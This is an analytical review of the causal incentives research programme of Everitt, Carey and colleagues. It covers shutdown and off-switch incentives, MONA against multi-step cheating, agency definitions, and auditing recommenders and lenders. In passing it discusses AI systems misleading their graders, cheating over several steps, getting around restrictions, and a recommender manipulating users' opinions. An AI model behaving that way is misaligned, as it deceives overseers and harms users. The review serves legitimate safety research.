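The best support for Everitt's view is Langlois and Everitt's study of off-switches, where the causal analysis correctly predicted behaviour that contradicted an earlier explanation. The comparison of safety proposals achieved less.

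### Specifications for safer systems

Carey hopes that a precise account of what makes a system controllable could guide designers, much as causal definitions of fairness have. Early definitions of fairness were statistical, requiring for instance that a lender accept the same share of applicants from every group. Researchers later proposed causal definitions, under which race or gender must not influence the decision, or must not do so through certain causal paths, and then built algorithms to satisfy them.

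At the end of his thesis, he judges his work a success at making safety problems clearer. His main example is path-specific objectives, which treat several safety problems as incentives on different delicate variables and several existing remedies as versions of one method. He calls the work's application to safe design a "partial success at this stage", citing the simulated recommender, the tests of intention on language models, and proposals for measuring manipulation and auditing systems.

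Carey's grade for design seems fair, but his grade for clarity is somewhat generous, because his main example is a paper he co-wrote, and clear concepts should also help people who did not invent them. He is more modest about his chapter on the value of information, which he calls "at least mildly relevant" to causal approaches to AI safety.

Carey advises researchers to start from a safety problem and use incentive concepts where they arise, instead of developing concepts and then looking for uses. His example is getting AI systems to explain their decisions. For a system that judges loan applications, response incentives could show which facts about an applicant would change an optimal decision. But a rejected applicant would also want to know whether her income or her postcode counted more, and response incentives do not measure that. The system might also be unable to report its reasons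 even if doing so would benefit it, a problem that has little to do with incentives.

The shutdown theorem also began with a problem, and it leaves designers with the practical question of how to keep an overseer vigilant. Carey says the field needs a theory of this, and in particular of how to give an AI system an incentive to tell the overseer everything she needs to know. An indifferent agent has no such incentive, so designers would need a different kind of objective.

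MONA's history also fits the advice, since its inventors wanted to prevent multi-step cheating and seem to have used the diagram mainly to explain their solution. This is some evidence against the view that specifications are the main benefit. A team that starts from the problem may find that older ideas, such as rewarding approval, are enough.

### A theory of agency

In their 2023 introduction, Everitt and colleagues began with broad questions, such as how people can keep their autonomy as they delegate more decisions to digital assistants, and presented causality as a source of conceptual tools for answering them. The ambition was broad enough that a slide in the tutorial Carey and colleagues gave that year included manipulation, blame and gratitude alongside the incentive concepts.

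A theory of agency could be useful even to people who don't use causal diagrams, if it leads to tests of behaviour. The first such tests are for intention and goal-directedness, and DeepMind's causal research has moved in this direction. These tests avoid some of the difficulty of mapping a system's surroundings, but they depend on a good account of what an agent is.

Everitt helped develop an account that treats a system as an agent if changing the effects of its actions would change its behavior. He acknowledges that the account has a gap. When a reader asked whether a spinal reflex counts as an agent, Everitt answered that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so its agency comes from evolution, much as a thermostat's comes from its designers. He would like to define "proper agents", which can adapt to a new environment without evolving or being redesigned,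 but he described his ideas about this as half-developed.

This distinction matters for safety. If engineers block one route to a goal, a system that only repeats what it learned in training may keep trying that route, while a system that can adapt will look for another. If a definition counts both as agents, a safety team cannot use it to tell which kind of system it has.

Everitt has also suggested that researchers studying the foundations of agency should pay more attention to human agency. In his view, one way people can lose agency is by having a recommender system change their values. He thinks existing work on artificial agents that modify themselves might help explain such changes. His suggestion addresses the worry about manipulation more directly than a goal-directedness score does, but so far it is only a direction for research.

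### Auditing, fairness and law

Everitt and colleagues presented their 2021 results as a way to help evaluate the safety and fairness of AI systems, and Carey adds legal and ethical analysis as further uses. The graphical criteria don't measure how strong an influence is, but that is less of a drawback here. If a rule forbids a lender from letting race influence its decisions at all, an auditor needs to know whether race has any influence, and the size of that influence is secondary.

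An auditor could also use the concept of a response incentive to judge whether retraining a model would fix a fault. If she changes the race on an application and the decision changes, she knows only that this model is at fault. But if there is a response incentive on race, every optimal policy has the same fault, so retraining on the same objective and inputs is unlikely to help.

Legal questions about intent are harder, partly because there is more than one way to define it. Carey compares the policy an agent chose with an alternative, and distinguishes two definitions:

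- **Subtractive intent:** without its effect on the variable, the chosen policy would be no better than the alternative.
- **Additive intent:** with that same effect, the alternative would be at least as good as the chosen policy.

The recommender shows how they can disagree. Suppose that the click rates are as before, and that users with hardened opinions still click on 30 per cent of moderate posts:

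| | User's opinions moderate | User's opinions hardened |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate posts | 30% | 30% |
| Polarising posts | 20% | 50% |

The recommender shows polarising posts, which would do worse than moderate ones if they didn't change the user's opinions. It therefore has subtractive intent to change her opinions. But moderate posts would still get only 30 per cent even if they hardened her opinions too, so the recommender has no additive intent to change them.

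Carey proves that the additive definition is equivalent to one that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner published in 2018. A court that adopted this definition could clear this recommender of intending to change the user's opinions, even though the recommender would have shown moderate posts if polarising ones had no effect on those opinions. Lawmakers would benefit from knowing this before choosing a definition. But an auditor would need all the numbers in the table to apply either definition, and a company's logs may not contain them.

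### What outsiders have said

Few people outside the programme have published an overall judgement of it. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), a survey of research agendas, says the programme originally aimed to design environments in which agents lack an incentive to defect, and now aims to understand agents. It estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers worked on the agenda, compared with more than a hundred on interpretability. It lists critiques of the agenda as "not found".

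The survey probably found no critiques of the agenda because it had received little attention, not because everyone approved. The reviewers were not specialists in most of the agendas and spent only about an hour on each, and Armstrong and Gorman's criticism had been public for three years. The survey also found no critiques of several other small agendas, whereas it lists seven for interpretability. The agenda had not disappeared a year later, when *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) listed the Causal Incentives Working Group among Google DeepMind's safety teams.

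A summary of the 2021 progress report was drafted for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research. It explains what the diagrams are for and describes three applications, but does not compare their value with that of experimental work.

Criticism in forum discussions is more direct. One critic objected that the approach misses many important incentives, such as an agent's incentive to influence a variable that does not itself lead to reward. A supporter of the agenda agreed on the facts but thought they left more room for optimism. This reply resembles Everitt's response to Armstrong and Gorman, and it suggests that the disagreement is more about whether the remaining problems are worth a researcher's time than about what the theorems prove.

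### What would favour one answer over another

An experiment could test Everitt's claim about clarity. Researchers would look for harmful incentives in unfamiliar training proposals, half of them using causal diagrams and the other half using written descriptions that take as long to read. If the researchers with diagrams found more harmful incentives, but engineers could fix a known problem equally well without a diagram, the diagrams would be useful mainly for clarifying problems rather than designing solutions.

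Evidence for Carey's hope about specifications would have to come from building a system to meet one. For example, a team could require, before training begins, that a model gain nothing by influencing its grader's beliefs, and then choose a reward that meets this requirement. The result would support Carey's hope if the model misled its graders less often than one built by an equally careful team without the specification, and still performed well enough to use.

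A theory of agency should help predict what models do in new situations. Researchers could measure models' goal-directedness in ordinary tasks, then see which models try to get around a restriction they haven't encountered before. For the theory to be useful here, the goal-directedness scores would need to predict this better than a count of how often each model had cheated in the past.

Strong evidence that causal analysis helps with auditing would be a case where it changed the auditor's decision. For example, a regulator might find that any good model trained on a lender's objective would respond to race, and order the lender to change the objective instead of retraining the model. Auditors would have little use for the causal diagram if they could always reach the same decision by altering applications and checking how the model responded.
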